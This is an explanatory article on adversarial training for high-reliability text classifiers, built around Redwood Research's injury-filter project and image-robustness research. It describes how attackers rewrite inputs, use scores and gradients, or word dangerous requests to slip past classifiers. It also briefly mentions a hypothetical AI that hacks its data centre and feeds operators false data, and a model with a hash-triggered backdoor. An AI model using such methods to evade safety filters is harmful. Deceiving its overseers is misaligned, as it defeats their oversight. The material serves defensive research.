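# Adversarial training for high-reliability classifiers: how attacker limits and example budgets shape the result

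## What high reliability means and where adversarial training comes in

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. AI developers often use one as a filter that scores how likely each piece of text is to be harmful and blocks the text if the score is too high. Developers want a high-reliability classifier to miss almost nothing, because a single miss could do serious damage. Adversarial training is one method they use. People or programs search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, known as adversarial examples. The developers then label these inputs correctly and train the classifier on them, usually over several rounds. The method comes from research on image recognition in the 2010s, and AI safety researchers later adapted it for text.

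### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The score is the classifier's estimated probability that an input is bad. Operators pick a threshold, and the system blocks any input that scores above it. The false negative rate is the share of bad inputs the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks.

Suppose a text generator writes 10,000 sentences, 100 of them bad. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks 90 of the bad sentences and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the operators lower the threshold to 0.05, the classifier also blocks sentences that it rates as only slightly likely to be bad. It then misses only 2 bad sentences but blocks 990 harmless ones, so the false negative rate falls to 2% and the false positive rate rises to 10%. About one in 980 accepted sentences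 is bad at the first threshold, and about one in 4,500 at the second.

The operators have traded one error for the other without changing the classifier. Two bad sentences still score below 0.05, and catching them by moving the threshold again might mean blocking nearly everything. At some point, the operators have to train the classifier to change its scores.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this kind built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The generator, a language model, receives three sentences of fan fiction and writes one more, which must not introduce any new injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, scores each candidate sentence, and the system keeps drawing candidates until the classifier accepts one. This combination is called a filtered generator. A failure is an injurious sentence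 that the classifier accepts. The team used fictional injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people without special training can recognise an injury and fairly small models can do the task acceptably.

### Average performance and the failure that must not happen

Most machine learning aims to do well on average, which is enough for most purposes. A spam filter that errs once in a thousand messages is a good one. Ziegler and colleagues describe a different goal, in which a system must avoid catastrophic failures in deployment and is also measured on how well it does its ordinary job. In the injury task, human raters judge the quality of the stories, and a catastrophic failure is an injury that the classifier accepts. Without the quality measure, the problem would be trivial, since a classifier that blocks everything never misses an injury.

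The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad a failure would be. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler and the host count reliability in "nines", so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. Ziegler wanted as many nines as possible on ordinary inputs. He contrasted this with academic work on robust image classifiers, where withstanding half of the attacks is a typical result.

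Ordinary training has trouble with the later nines because it has nothing to correct when a failure never appears in the training data. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer who can pay people to closely check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, then deploys the system to produce hundreds of millions. For example, if the system fails once in a million outputs, checking 50,000 of them has about a 5% chance of finding even one failure. Over 200 million outputs in deployment, the same system would fail about 200 times.

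That calculation assumes that deployment looks just like training, which often isn't true. Users submit inputs that nobody thought of, and some deliberately look for inputs that break the system. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more generally that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

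The approach assumes that overseers can recognise a failure when shown one but cannot check every output. Finding a failure is useful only if someone can label it, which requires recognising it. Overseers need the classifier because they cannot do all the filtering themselves.

The assumption that a judge can recognize failures is reasonable for injuries in fan fiction but much less so for far more capable systems. Paul Christiano (2019), in *Learning with catastrophes*, warns that a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks inoffensive to a human judge. He proposes that the judge should be a team of people and AI more competent than the system being trained. Alignment Research Center also assumes a working catastrophe detector for the sake of argument, but admits in an appendix that it does not know how to build one. A later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, adds that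 developers cannot safely test for some failures at all.

The judge must also decide which failures to count against the system. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that if the judge looks only at outcomes and the world can do anything, some possible world produces a catastrophe whatever the system does, and no training could fix that. The essay partly addresses this by counting a case only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation it could fairly have been expected to handle. For a text filter, this means that the person labelling a sentence has to be able to tell, from the text the classifier saw, that the classifier should have caught it.

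### From altered images to a formula

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image recognition, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to compute such changes and trained on the altered images. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of altered images before adversarial training and 17.9% after. But its average confidence in the remaining wrong answers was 81.4%, which makes those errors hard to catch by adjusting a confidence threshold.

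Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into a formula of a type that they trace back to Wald and the field of robust optimisation. In slightly more general notation, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $f_\theta(x')$ is the score the classifier gives the input $x'$ with those weights. The pair $(x,y)$ is an ordinary input with its correct label, $D$ is the source of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. $A(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for $x$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the score is, given the label.

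In the formula, the attacker first picks the allowed substitute with the highest loss for each ordinary input. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of these losses. If the attacker can't change anything, $A(x)$ contains only $x$ and the formula describes ordinary training.

Suppose a classifier gives an injurious sentence a score of 0.9. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the score, the loss on that sentence is 0.11. Of two allowed rewrites, both still injurious, one scores 0.6 (loss 0.51) and the other scores 0.02 (loss 3.91). Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.11, which leaves almost nothing to fix, whereas the inner maximum is 3.91. But an attacker who tries only the first rewrite finds a loss of 0.51, which makes the classifier look much safer than it is.

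Every real search is in that attacker's position to some degree. The highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the size of the gap is usually unknown. The set $A(x)$ is far too large to search exhaustively, and the loss has many separate peaks, so a search that climbs steadily uphill can stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They concluded that other uphill searches would rarely find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

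The formula is attractive because no allowed attack would succeed if the true maximum were small for every input. But training may not be able to make the maximum small. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly against their strongest attacks. This was impressive for 2017, but far below the 90% needed for the first nine.

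Two features of the formula matter when the inputs are text. First, the outer part is still an average, so its value can be low even when a rare input $x$ has many failures around it, unless $A(x)$ for more common inputs is wide enough to include those failures. Second, the label $y$ stays fixed while $x$ changes. This is usually safe with images, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues describe their method as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. But changing one word of a story may remove the injury, so in the injury task the label has to describe the rewritten text $x'$, and a person has to supply it.

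### The same idea as a worst-case guarantee

Christiano had a different reason for turning to adversarial training. His *Learning with catastrophes*, first published in 2016, defines a catastrophe as something that people will not accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, an oracle can determine whether any given behaviour is catastrophic, but there is no time to consult it in deployment.

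With unlimited questions to the oracle, one could run the system in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to its training data with a penalty, and repeat until no catastrophes remain. But this search grows exponentially, so Christiano replaces it with an adversary that learns to produce situations in which the system fails. Before each real episode, the two play a fixed number of games. If the adversary wins one, the system trains on that failure and the count starts again. Once the adversary has lost them all, the system may go on to the real episode, in the hope that if the adversary couldn't produce a catastrophe, a real situation can't either. Christiano wrote that the approach had serious problems and would probably not work on its own.

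This line of thought led fairly directly to the injury classifier. Ziegler and colleagues cite both Christiano's 2019 writing on worst-case guarantees and the image work as sources for adversarial training, and they credit Christiano with proposing the project. This work mainly gave them a goal. An attacker in the image literature usually has to stay close to a given picture, but their attacker could write any story that contained a new injury the classifier missed.

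### Three things called a budget

Researchers use the "budget" of an attack to mean at least three different things. It helps to distinguish them because more of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

One sense of "budget" is the set of constraints on the attacker, $A$ in the formula. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) uses "adversarial budget" this way, for a limit on how much the attacker may change an image. If $A$ is too narrow, training can fully succeed against the attacks in $A$ and still leave the classifier vulnerable to attacks outside it. Widening $A$ gives the classifier more to learn, and Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks took considerably larger networks than classifying ordinary images did. With text, a wide $A$ also lets in sentences so strange or ambiguous that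 people disagree about the label.

Attack effort is the work of searching $A$, measured in hours for people and in computation or queries for programs. It matters because training on changes sampled at random from $A$ gives almost no protection. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes of the same permitted size. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 17.9% for the network trained on deliberately chosen changes.

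The search can be useful even when it uses little compute. *Fast is better than free* (Wong and Rice, 2020) reports training a CIFAR10 classifier in 6 minutes, using a one-step search from a random starting point, to a level of robustness that had taken earlier work 10 hours. The paper also identifies "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to withstand the one-step search while its resistance to a stronger one collapses, so a developer who tested only with the one-step search would see excellent results and miss the collapse.

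Too little search effort leaves failures inside $A$ undiscovered. The transcript of AXRP's interview quotes an extreme case from the injury work, a model that misbehaves whenever the SHA-256 hash of its input (a scrambled version of it) begins with 80 zero bits. Such inputs are meant to be too rare for brute-force search to find but common enough to appear in a large deployment. The number looks too high for that, since only about one random input in $10^{24}$ would qualify and no deployment would hit one by chance. The example works with 25 zero bits, or about one input in 34 million, because 50,000 random checks would almost certainly miss the failure while 200 million outputs would include it about six times. How much effort is enough also depends on who attacks later. According to Alignment Research Center, one way failures survive adversarial training is that users search with more resources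 than the developers did.

The last sense is the example count, the number of labelled adversarial examples available for training. For images it hardly matters, because a program can make a new example at every training step and copy the original image's label. Goodfellow and colleagues continually generated new examples against the current version of the network. When people have to write or check each example, there are few of them, and some target an earlier version of the classifier. Training might then fail to fix a real weakness that the search found, because a handful of examples may teach the classifier about those particular sentences but little about the kind of failure they belong to. The count can also grow without the search finding new weaknesses. A contractor might spend a full day writing a few dozen examples that all use the same trick, or someone might paraphrase one discovery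 a thousand times.

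## Defining the failure and setting the threshold

Attackers succeed when they produce a miss, so before looking for misses, developers have to define the failure for the people who label text and set a threshold for the classifier's scores. Redwood Research found that it could set the injury classifier's threshold very low, but its researchers later wished they had defined injury differently.

### What counts as an injury

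Redwood Research called the three story sentences the prompt, the added sentence the completion, and the two together a snippet. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to answer "Yes" if, on the most natural reading, the completion introduces a new injury to a living person or animal. A completion also counts if it reveals that an injury in the prompt was worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and must have begun by the end of the completion, so a completion that ends with a sword in mid-swing does not count. Death and illness count as injuries.

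Some cases in fan fiction are hard to classify under a definition like this. Buck Shlegeris gives examples in *Redwood Research's current project* (2021), written while the work was in progress. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so the labellers asked about vampires, who are undead but quite human, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. Surge AI, which supplied many of the labellers, mentions similar questions about zombies and about whether a hard shove or a slap is violent enough.

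The team could settle such cases with a ruling. It was harder to judge injuries that a careful reader could infer but the completion didn't describe. In one snippet that a contractor wrote to fool the classifier, John promises to text Sara about the weather if he manages to wound a man, and in the completion he texts her that snow is coming. In another, a woman jumps to her death and meets her mother in the afterlife, and the completion adds that her father is there too, so he must also have died. In an ordinary snippet from the test set, someone tells Logan that he didn't look so good last time. Ziegler and colleagues thought Logan had probably been hurt or ill, but he might have been drunk.

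In 2021 the team also did not count it as a failure when the classifier accepted an injury that the generator had not recognized either. In one example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion reads "A few did. And they were successful." Fil was presumably harmed, but when Shlegeris gave the snippet to smaller language models, they continued the story as if nothing had happened to him. The largest GPT-3 model, an OpenAI system of the time, did recognize the harm.

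The exemption is close to Christiano's idea of counting only failures that the system could fairly be expected to avoid. But Shlegeris did not know how often a model's continuations had to show understanding before a miss should count, and was unsure whether to excuse these misses at all. In the 2022 paper, Ziegler and colleagues make no such exemption.

### Labels and the missing "Unsure"

Over 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them produced more than 95% of the labels. Most were contractors. The team checked their answers on ten snippets against labels chosen by staff and later audited some of their work. Labellers did not know where a snippet came from. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure".

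In the training data, 89% of snippets had one labeller and the rest had at least two. If labels conflicted, a staff member's label took priority. Otherwise the team used the most common label, or the more injurious one if there was a tie. The team then treated every "Unsure" as injurious, because it wanted the classifier to block doubtful text. For the test data, two people labelled every snippet and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements.

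The two test labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. The higher adversarial rate makes sense because contractors were looking for text that a person would call injurious but the classifier would not, and such text is easiest to find near the edge of the definition. The ordinary rate is low partly because most ordinary snippets are plainly harmless. Only 2,447 of the 100,033 were labelled injurious, so the 391 disagreements amount to about one for every six injurious snippets. This matters because a few wrong labels can change a measured failure rate.

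The test labels had another problem, because a miscommunication with the labelling company left labellers of the ordinary test snippets without an "Unsure" option. The team then removed the option for the adversarial test snippets too, to keep the test data consistent. Forced to choose, labellers marked many borderline adversarial examples "Yes".

If "Unsure" had been available, the team could have reported doubtful misses separately from clear ones. Without it, a missed hint of injury counts the same as a missed stabbing, so the number of successful attacks overstates how often contractors got a clear injury past the classifier.

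Counting doubtful text as injurious makes more sense in training, where the main drawback is extra caution. In Filan's 2022 interview for AXRP, Ziegler regretted using the same broad definition for evaluation. He would have preferred to define failure narrowly and label the training data more broadly. For example, only injuries stated outright could count in the evaluation, while the training labels also covered hints. A classifier that let a hint through would then have used up some of its safety margin without failing.

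### Choosing the threshold

The team wanted the lowest threshold that did little harm to the stories. Asking raters to judge the filtered output again at every candidate threshold would have been slow, so the team collected one set of ratings and reused it.

Raters first compared pairs of completions that the unfiltered generator produced for the same prompt. They picked the better one or called a tie. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each prompt had 4 to 100 pairs, with more for prompts that rarely produced a low-scoring completion.

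The team then simulated the filter. For a threshold $\varepsilon$, it kept only the completions that scored below $\varepsilon$ and averaged their results, first within each prompt and then across prompts:

$$\tilde{Q}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \frac{1}{|S_n(\varepsilon)|}\sum_{y\in S_n(\varepsilon)} w(y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $S_n(\varepsilon)$ is the set of completions of prompt $n$ that score below $\varepsilon$, and $w(y)$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on the result of completion $y$'s comparison. A prompt with no completions scoring below $\varepsilon$ contributes 0.

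Suppose a prompt has four pairs, and three of the eight completions pass the filter: a win, a tie and a loss. The prompt contributes 0.5. A filter that accepted everything would score 50%, because the two completions in each pair always share one point. A score below 50% means the filter tends to keep the worse completions or sometimes rejects every completion for a prompt.

Finally, the team took the lowest $\varepsilon$ for which the bottom of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. (An appendix to the paper attributes the same thresholds to a different rule, a limit on how far filtering may shift the generator's outputs, and does not explain how the two rules fit together.)

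The team checked the result directly by having raters compare one filtered completion with one unfiltered completion for each of 5,000 prompts. If the filter accepted nothing in 100 attempts, that counted as a loss. The team tested four classifiers this way: a baseline with no adversarial training, and three more that each added another type of adversarial example to the training data.

| Classifier | Threshold | Preference for filtered text (95% interval) | Harmless snippets blocked |
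|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 49.3% ± 0.71 | 25.5% |
| + examples written by hand | 0.208% | 49.6% ± 0.72 | 27.0% |
| + automatic paraphrases | 0.174% | 49.2% ± 0.73 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 49.4% ± 0.67 | 24.5% |

These thresholds are much stricter than the one used when contractors wrote adversarial examples for training, when they only had to get the score below 5%. But a threshold of 0.18% does not mean that the filter accepts sentences with up to a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. Shlegeris called the scores of an earlier version "extremely uncalibrated" and wrote that a score of 10% corresponded to a much lower real chance. Poor calibration is a good reason to choose the threshold by its effects, as the team did.

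Ziegler and colleagues conclude that filtering did not significantly reduce quality. There may still have been a small loss, since all four estimates are below 50% and the interval for the paraphrase classifier ends just below 50%. Any loss can't have been large by this measure, because the lowest interval reaches down only to about 48.5%.

The filter blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. In use, it rejected 50–60% of the completions it checked, partly because difficult prompts take many draws. If only one completion in 20 passes, the system needs 20 draws on average and rejects 19. For some prompts, the filter accepted no completions. Several of those prompts described people in agony, but one was a potion recipe with daisy roots and another was about a man fishing.

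### Why stories can tolerate such a strict filter

A story can continue in many ways, so if the filter rejects a stabbing, the characters can argue or leave the room instead, and the story may be just as good. Filan contrasted this with Go, where only a narrow range of moves leads to a win. Ziegler agreed that this freedom had made it easier to maintain quality, and guessed that a filter this conservative would significantly reduce quality on more constrained tasks, such as writing a story with a particular outcome.

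A general assistant often has much less freedom. If someone asks how to clean a cut, almost any useful answer will mention an injury. Resampling produces more answers on the same subject, and a strict injury filter might reject them all. It might accept an answer that changes the subject, but that wouldn't help the person who asked. Blocking a quarter of harmless answers would make an assistant close to useless, so refusal rates matter a great deal for the jailbreak classifiers of 2025 and 2026.

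The quality test was also quite easy to pass. Shlegeris estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. A filtered generator that lost every comparison on that 1% and tied on all the others would still score 49.5%, well above the 48% limit. Shlegeris had considered testing on excerpts that the original author continued with an injury, but the published check used ordinary prompts. The result is good evidence that the filter does little harm to quality on a typical excerpt, but it provides almost no evidence about fight scenes.

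Raters also judged only the next sentence of a story. Their instructions were loose. They saw 30 examples and looked for coherent, grammatical sentences that made sense in the story. Ziegler expected a longer story written through the filter would probably get boring at some point, which a comparison of single sentences would miss.

The raters seem to have been fairly reliable. In a forum comment under the username dmz, Ziegler wrote that the team had checked 100 comparisons from an earlier round and disagreed with the raters on five. In four of those five, one side saw a tie and the other had a preference. The team did not measure how often raters agreed with one another.

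The low thresholds account for much of the reliability that Ziegler and colleagues report. The researchers call for further work on whether other open-ended writing tasks also tolerate low thresholds.

### Failures that require competence

The injury classifier could fail by misinterpreting the story. If it did not detect that John's message about snow meant a man was wounded, it let the sentence through. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) calls this a capability failure, because even a model that was "trying its best" could make the same mistake. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would teach researchers little about how to stop a model from doing harm it is capable of.

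Redwood Research therefore proposed studying failures that require competence. Its example is an AI that hacks into the data centre it runs in and feeds the operators false data so that everything looks fine. Only a very capable system could do this, and such a system could avoid it by not acting.

For the injury task, the proposal was to count only injuries that the completion describes vividly, and to make the final product a generator trained to avoid them, with no separate classifier. The change of product matters because a classifier that has learned nothing about injuries lets them through, whereas a generator with the same gap will almost never write a vivid one by chance. If a generator did fail, it must have learned something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to avoid such descriptions.

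This would make the experiment more informative, and vivid injuries should be easier to label. But Redwood Research had not tested whether a generator that can write such descriptions learns to avoid them reliably. Ziegler explained in replies to comments on the post that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks.

How vividly a completion describes an injury is also a poor measure of the model's competence. In one snippet from 2021, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the completion says that it had the effect you'd expect. The narrower definition would probably exclude this completion, even though the generator's further continuations suggested that it represented someone as having been hurt. In the interview, Ziegler acknowledged the opposite problem, that even a narrow definition of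 injury would include failures that are neither coherent nor deliberate.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model lacked the understanding or failed to use it. Quintin Pope, a commenter on the 2022 post, gave GPT-3 a snippet with an explicit death that the injury classifier had missed. GPT-3 also missed the death when Pope asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but found it when prompted to go through the text step by step.

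The larger omission is harm from plain misunderstanding. Ziegler acknowledged that such mistakes can cause trouble but expected them to become rarer as AI systems improve, while failures from misaligned goals might not. That is a reasonable way to choose a research problem about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but it is much less suitable for a filter that people are trying to fool. A skilled attacker can exploit the classifier's misunderstanding, for instance by wording a dangerous request so that the classifier doesn't recognise it.

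## Deciding what the attacker may change, see and spend

Developers who ask people or programs to attack a classifier must decide what the attacker may change, how much of the classifier it may see, how long it may search and who judges whether it succeeded. The attacker can find only the failures that these rules allow. If Redwood Research's contractors had been limited to swapping single words, for example, they would probably not have discovered that the injury classifier missed a wounding announced by a text message about snow.

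### Four kinds of constraint

In image research, the usual rule is a norm bound, which limits the size of a change by some mathematical measure. In a common version, the attacker receives a picture and may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The set of allowed substitutes is then

$$A(x)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}$$

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can change a pixel's brightness. A developer can instead let the attacker add a fixed number of tokens, make any edit that preserves the meaning, or submit any text.

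| What the attacker may do | Who supplies the true label | What a developer can guarantee | How relevant the failures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change each pixel slightly | A rule that copies the original label | Sometimes, that no allowed change to a given image works | Low for most real attackers |
| Add up to $k$ tokens | The same rule, if added tokens can't change the meaning; otherwise a person | Sometimes, that no allowed addition to a given text works | Moderate, since real attackers can also reword the text |
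| Make any edit that keeps the meaning | A person, or a model that may be wrong | Very little, since "same meaning" has no exact boundary | High if the attacker has a particular message to get through |
| Submit anything | A person | Only that a particular search found nothing | High, but some failures may never occur in use |

A simple defence can give a guarantee against added tokens. Suppose the attacker may add at most 20 tokens to the end of a text. The filter scores the whole text, then the text without its last token, and so on until it has removed 20 tokens. It blocks the text if any of these 21 versions scores above the threshold. One of these versions is the original text, so if the filter would have blocked the original, it also blocks the attacked text, whatever the attacker added.

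This guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the original. Harmless text also has 21 chances to be wrongly blocked. The copied label can be wrong too. For example, "He stabbed the guard" describes an injury, but "He stabbed the guard in his dream" arguably doesn't.

### The case against small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Papers on small changes often mentioned stop signs altered to fool self-driving cars, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture.

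Email spammers have even more freedom, because they write the message from scratch and only need it to deliver the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues call such a message a content-constrained input. People trying to get past a jailbreak classifier have similar freedom, since they can use any wording that gets them a useful answer.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it counts as a large change under the usual norms because most pixels take on a neighbour's value.

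An attacker may not need to change anything. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, they can submit ordinary images until one is misclassified, which takes about 20 attempts on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. They point out that many defences against small changes increased the error rate on ordinary images and so made this attack easier.

They also tested Mądry and colleagues' network on a dataset of handwritten digits, where it was then the best defence against small changes. When they altered background pixels but left the digit readable, the network withstood none of the attacks. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network's internals and typically found an error within six queries.

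### What bounded sets make possible

Norm bounds have a practical advantage, because a program can score attacks without human help by copying the original label to the changed input. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. They write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

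An altered example keeps the original's label, which is reliable only if the limits on the attacker's changes preserve the correct answer. To illustrate work by Bartoldson and colleagues, LLNL, a US national laboratory, shows a picture altered by a strong attack and asks readers whether it looks more like a horse or a dog. If people can't agree, it is unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake.

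Bounded sets also allow proofs. Suppose a very simple classifier computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and calls an input bad if the result is positive. If the attacker can change each component of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the result can fall by at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights of 2 and −1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attacker can lower the result by at most 0.3. A bad input with a result of 0.5 therefore stays positive under every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has thought of. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the attacker can lower the result by 0.6, which is enough to make it negative.

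For neural networks, the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers can instead calculate an upper limit on how far an allowed attack could lower the result. If that limit is small enough, no allowed attack works, but if it is too large, they still don't know whether one does. Nobody can do a similar calculation for "any story that contains a new injury", because nobody can define that set precisely.

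Limiting the attacker to a bounded set of inputs makes it possible to prove that none of them fools the classifier, but many defence papers relied on searching for successful attacks instead. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be weaker than reported.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how to weigh errors on ordinary images. He argued that the weight should depend on the conditions the classifier will face, including how often attackers are present. In one comparison that counted every error equally, a defence against small changes was worth using only if attackers making such changes were present at least 7.1% of the time. A developer who cares far more about missed attacks than about other errors might accept the defence even if attackers were much rarer.

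### Unrestricted inputs and human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without a norm bound. Defenders would submit models that labelled an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstained. A model could abstain on up to 20% of a set of ordinary images but had to label the rest correctly. It could abstain on any number of attackers' images, but one confident error would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

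Attackers could submit any image, so people had to label them. At least three people would judge each image, and the organisers would reject it if any of them was unsure. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and to fill at least half the picture. "Unrestricted" meant only that the image didn't have to resemble an existing one. A bird partly hidden by a branch was not allowed, although a deployed system might well have to classify one.

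One argument against norm bounds is that attackers can easily produce recognisable pictures outside them. Brown and colleagues make a weaker argument, calculating that images within the usual norm bound of a standard test set make up a tiny share of all possible images. This is weak because nearly all possible images are random static that nobody would call a bird or a bicycle.

The contest was to begin with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. To show that success in the warm-up might mean little, the organisers built a defence that stopped two of the attacks without making the model any better at telling birds from bicycles. The defence added random noise to the image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the boundary that one attack tried to follow, and the rounding hid the small changes in score that the other relied on.

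Defenders generally have a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method first, because they can collect examples of that method and train on them. Brown and colleagues therefore wanted attackers to see each defence before choosing how to attack it, with new attacks published every week.

It seems the full contest never took place. A status note from April 2020 on the software index Ecosyste.ms says the organisers were checking a claimed solution to the warm-up and preparing to launch the contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to the listing in Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

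### The injury project's rules

Ziegler and colleagues also let attackers submit text that did not resemble any existing snippet, as long as it followed a set format. The prompt had to contain exactly three full stops, with nothing after the last one. The completion had to end with a full stop and could contain others only within its first 16 characters. The whole snippet could be at most 256 tokens long.

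These limits matched the text the classifier was built to read, but they also ruled out some kinds of attack. For example, a contractor could not spread the clues to an injury over several pages. The rules limited the number of full stops rather than sentences, so the one in "Dr." counted towards the limit but an exclamation mark did not.

Within the format, contractors could write whatever they liked. In the later tool-assisted rewrites, they started from an existing injurious snippet, which mainly saved them from having to invent a story. They could edit both the prompt and the completion, and the new version didn't have to keep the same injury or plot as long as the completion was still clearly injurious. This gave them more freedom than a rule that every edit must preserve the meaning.

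### Scores, gradients and queries

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the classifier. With white-box access, they have its weights and can calculate how each part of the input affects the score. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see the results, which may be exact scores or just "accepted" and "blocked". Developers can also limit the number of queries. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone after their first prohibited upload, which would leave them very few chances to experiment.

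The injury project's contractors had an intermediate level of access. They saw the exact score, so they could tell whether an edit had helped even when the classifier still blocked the snippet. During the tool-assisted rewrites, the interface also highlighted influential tokens using gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each token's internal representation. This gave the contractors white-box information without requiring them to handle the weights.

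Giving attackers more access in training than real attackers would have usually helps, because the developer wants to find as many failures as possible for the money. Hiding the score from users may slow attackers down, but it doesn't remove any failures. Brown and colleagues gave attackers the weights and the training code because they wanted models that made no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes were hard to find.

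A white-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights, can always ignore them and do what a black-box attacker does, so more access should never make the best possible attack less successful. If a developer reports that a classifier withstands white-box attacks better than black-box ones, the white-box search was probably poor. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and found worrying examples in published work.

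### Checking that an attack is valid

Attackers who can write anything can also submit text that isn't a failure. The injury project told contractors to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but many were not labeled that way. Among the training examples, 46% of the 1,492 written by hand and 62% of the 4,904 tool-assisted rewrites were labeled injurious. The rest could still be useful in training as harmless text, but they did not show that the classifier had missed an injury. Counting every submission as a successful attack would therefore greatly overestimate the number of failures.

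In the final test, each rewrite got two labels, with a third to break ties, and 84% were labelled injurious. Brown and colleagues used a much stricter rule, under which one doubtful judge was enough to reject an image. This keeps attackers from gaining anything from borderline cases, many of which a majority vote would accept. But it can also discard real failures that one judge finds hard to recognise.

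Human checks also limit how many attacks a developer can accept. Brown and colleagues planned to take only ten a day from each team for this reason. Ziegler told AXRP that the need for human checks was one of the main obstacles to automatic attacks in the injury project. A program could edit a snippet until its score fell, but a person still had to check whether the snippet described an injury. He argued that if another model could make that judgment, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

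The exception is a model that is good enough to check attacks but takes too much compute to run on every output. In Redwood Research's 2021 account of the project, Shlegeris made a similar point about ensembles (groups of models whose judgements are combined), which could help find errors but would take too much compute to use in the final filter.

### Whether the attacker may write the completion

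The filter's job was to stop one generator from describing injuries, so the team could have limited attackers to text that this generator would write. The team's first goal, in 2021, was similar. It wanted a classifier good enough that nobody could find a prompt for which the filtered generator had a noticeable chance of describing an injury. The attacker would choose the prompt, and the generator would write the completion. By the 2022 paper, contractors could write both.

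Suppose $G(y\mid p)$ is the probability that the generator writes completion $y$ after prompt $p$. $S$ is the set of completions that the filter accepts for that prompt, and $I$ is the set of injurious ones. If the filter keeps drawing until it accepts something, the chance that the result is injurious is

$$F(p)=\frac{\sum_{y\in I\cap S}G(y\mid p)}{\sum_{y\in S}G(y\mid p)}$$

An attacker who controls only the prompt has to find a $p$ that makes $F(p)$ reasonably large. An attacker who also writes the completion needs only one injurious $y$ that the classifier accepts, even if the generator would almost never produce it.

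The main objection to letting contractors write completions is that the team might spend scarce contractor time on failures that would never happen. If the generator would produce a certain kind of sentence once in $10^{15}$ draws, that kind of sentence will almost certainly not appear in hundreds of millions of outputs. Ziegler acknowledged in the interview that staying close to ordinary text helps if the aim is reliability on ordinary inputs.

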